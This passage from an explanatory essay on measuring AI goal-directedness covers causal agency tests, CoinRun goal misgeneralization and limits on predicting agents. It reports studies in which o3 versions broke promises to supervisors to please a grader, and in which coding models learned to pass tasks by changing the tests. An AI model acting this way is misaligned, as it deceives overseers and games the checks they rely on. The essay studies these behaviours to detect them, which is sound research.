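In the second row, the cheese moves, and a mouse that wants it and has learned the odds should switch from right to left. In the third row, the cheese is still usually on the right, but the ice now reverses most steps, so the mouse has to step away from the cheese to reach it. A mouse with a smell reflex would keep stepping towards the cheese. The two mice behave identically on ordinary ground, and both have zero within-situation entropy throughout.

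In the last row, the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. If it stops responding to the cheese's location here, it was responding because of what its steps could achieve. Researchers can also test whether the mouse values the right-hand square for its own sake by breaking the link between its position and the cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, reaching a particular square was only a means of getting the cheese.

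A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to changed consequences but the finished policy generally doesn't. Language models are harder to classify because a model with fixed weights can still act differently when its prompt describes a change.

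Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the compression test in *Agents and Devices*. First, if a system makes only one yes/no decision, as with the mouse whose cheese never moves, every policy already has a very short description, so no goal can compress it further. Second, the test considers only what a system actually does. An observer might classify a rock as an agent because it happens to be the right size to block a pipe and stop the water, even though the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. This second objection seems right, and it applies to any score calculated from existing behavior, including MEG. A compression measure can avoid it only if the recorded behavior already includes situations in which the actions had different effects.

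The causal test can also mistake habits for goal-directed behavior. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn over many trials and measure its policy once it has settled. A rat with a strong habit might also stop pressing if it had enough time to learn that pressing no longer worked. It would then count as an agent even though it failed the devaluation test. To detect a habit, researchers need to observe the system after it has the relevant information but before it can relearn the action by trial and error.

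### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

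A success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a program that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from a weak preference for coins.

For a more careful comparison, Langosco and colleagues measured how often their agent would have missed the coin if the coin had been invisible. The agent missed the visible coin less often, so it was probably not ignoring the coin completely.

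Moving the coin showed that it was not the agent's main goal, but it didn't show whether the agent had a different goal or just a habit of moving right. Avoiding obstacles on the way to the end of the level looks like pursuing one goal by varied means. But one agent in *CoinRun* reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it with the coin visible behind, which looks more like a habit. A level whose exit could be reached only by going left for a while would help separate the two explanations.

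More varied training reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level could find them anywhere in new levels. So the training environment needs some variation, but it doesn't have to include every position the agent will later face.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

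Language models can pose a similar problem when programs grade them during reinforcement learning. If a grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that tries to follow their intentions behaves just like one that tries to score well with the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare this with CoinRun in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Instead of moving the coin, they change what the model believes the grader rewards.

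*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes the method in detail. For each belief, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if the belief were true, and then trained the model on them. The documents covered what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so the model couldn't copy a described response. Putting the same information in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test.

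Changing only a model's belief about the grader isn't enough, because a model that learns that the grader rewards a compact style of code might start using it on the assumption that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained one copy to believe that the grader wanted the compact style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the longer one. A second copy learned the reverse. They measured how much more often the model used the compact style when the grader wanted it than when the other party did.

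To check this measure, they trained models to please a particular party and tested whether the measure identified that party. It usually did, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then either break the promise or leave the job unfinished. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other believed the opposite. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rates,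 assuming the two beliefs are equally common.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Entropy under each belief (nats) | Dependence on belief (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.67 and 0.55 | 0.015 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 0.39 and 0.30 | 0.35 |

The later version was more predictable under both beliefs. The model probably did not value honesty, because the copy that believed the grader wanted the job finished usually broke its promise. An observer who saw only the other copy, which broke its promise 9% of the time, might have concluded that the model did value honesty. A second task, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

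This is fairly strong evidence against a fixed habit, because the model's behavior depended on its beliefs about what would earn reward. It doesn't show that reward was the model's ultimate goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that also covers a model pleasing its grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. They also expect the tendency to vary between settings, and their evidence that it increased during training comes from a single run.

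The measure also rose after training that rewarded cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by changing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

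A small gap is harder to interpret because the model's behavior may stay the same if the intervention didn't work, as with a rat that still likes the pellets. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times, and some models could state the new belief when asked but didn't reliably use it in a task. Training on the documents could also change the model in ways unrelated to the belief, and the researchers did not test broadly for such changes.

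### Limits on predicting behavior in new environments

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what the system will do after an intervention. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for systems that choose whatever their internal model of the world predicts will best serve their goal. They first assume that the observer knows the goal and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

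In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, called A and B here, to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI is then considered for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The table shows two internal models that fit all the existing data equally well:

| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B | AI chooses |
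|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The data can't distinguish between these models because only 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure naturally. Among them, treatment B worked every time and treatment A half the time, which contributes 20 percentage points to B's overall advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure fixed at that level. Their responses could raise or lower B's advantage by up to 60 points, so the AI might believe that B is anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better.

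Bellot and colleagues derive a general condition for when an observer can rule out a decision. Past behavior reveals more when the new circumstances are more familiar. In this example, suppose B kept the same advantage among patients who naturally had that blood pressure. The observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A only if those patients made up more than two thirds of the total.

If the AI learns that the environment has changed, but the observer doesn't know how it changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, no matter how much past behavior they have seen. Observing the AI in several environments or knowing which variables affect which others can narrow the range of possible choices. These are worst-case limits, and an observer with good reasons to think some internal models more plausible than others could make a better guess.

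Prediction is even harder when the observer is unsure of the goal. The medical AI might pursue its own idea of health instead of the measured outcome. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they again can't rule anything out from past behavior. If they know that good measured outcomes are also good by the AI's own measure at least 90% of the time, they can conclude that the AI believes B is at most 64 points worse than A, compared with 40 points when the goal is known.

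The observer also needs to know what happens after each decision, including those the AI rarely makes. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the available data include examples of every decision, perhaps because the AI explored before settling on a policy. A system that has always had zero within-situation entropy doesn't meet this condition, because it has only ever taken one action in each situation, so the data don't include the results of the others.
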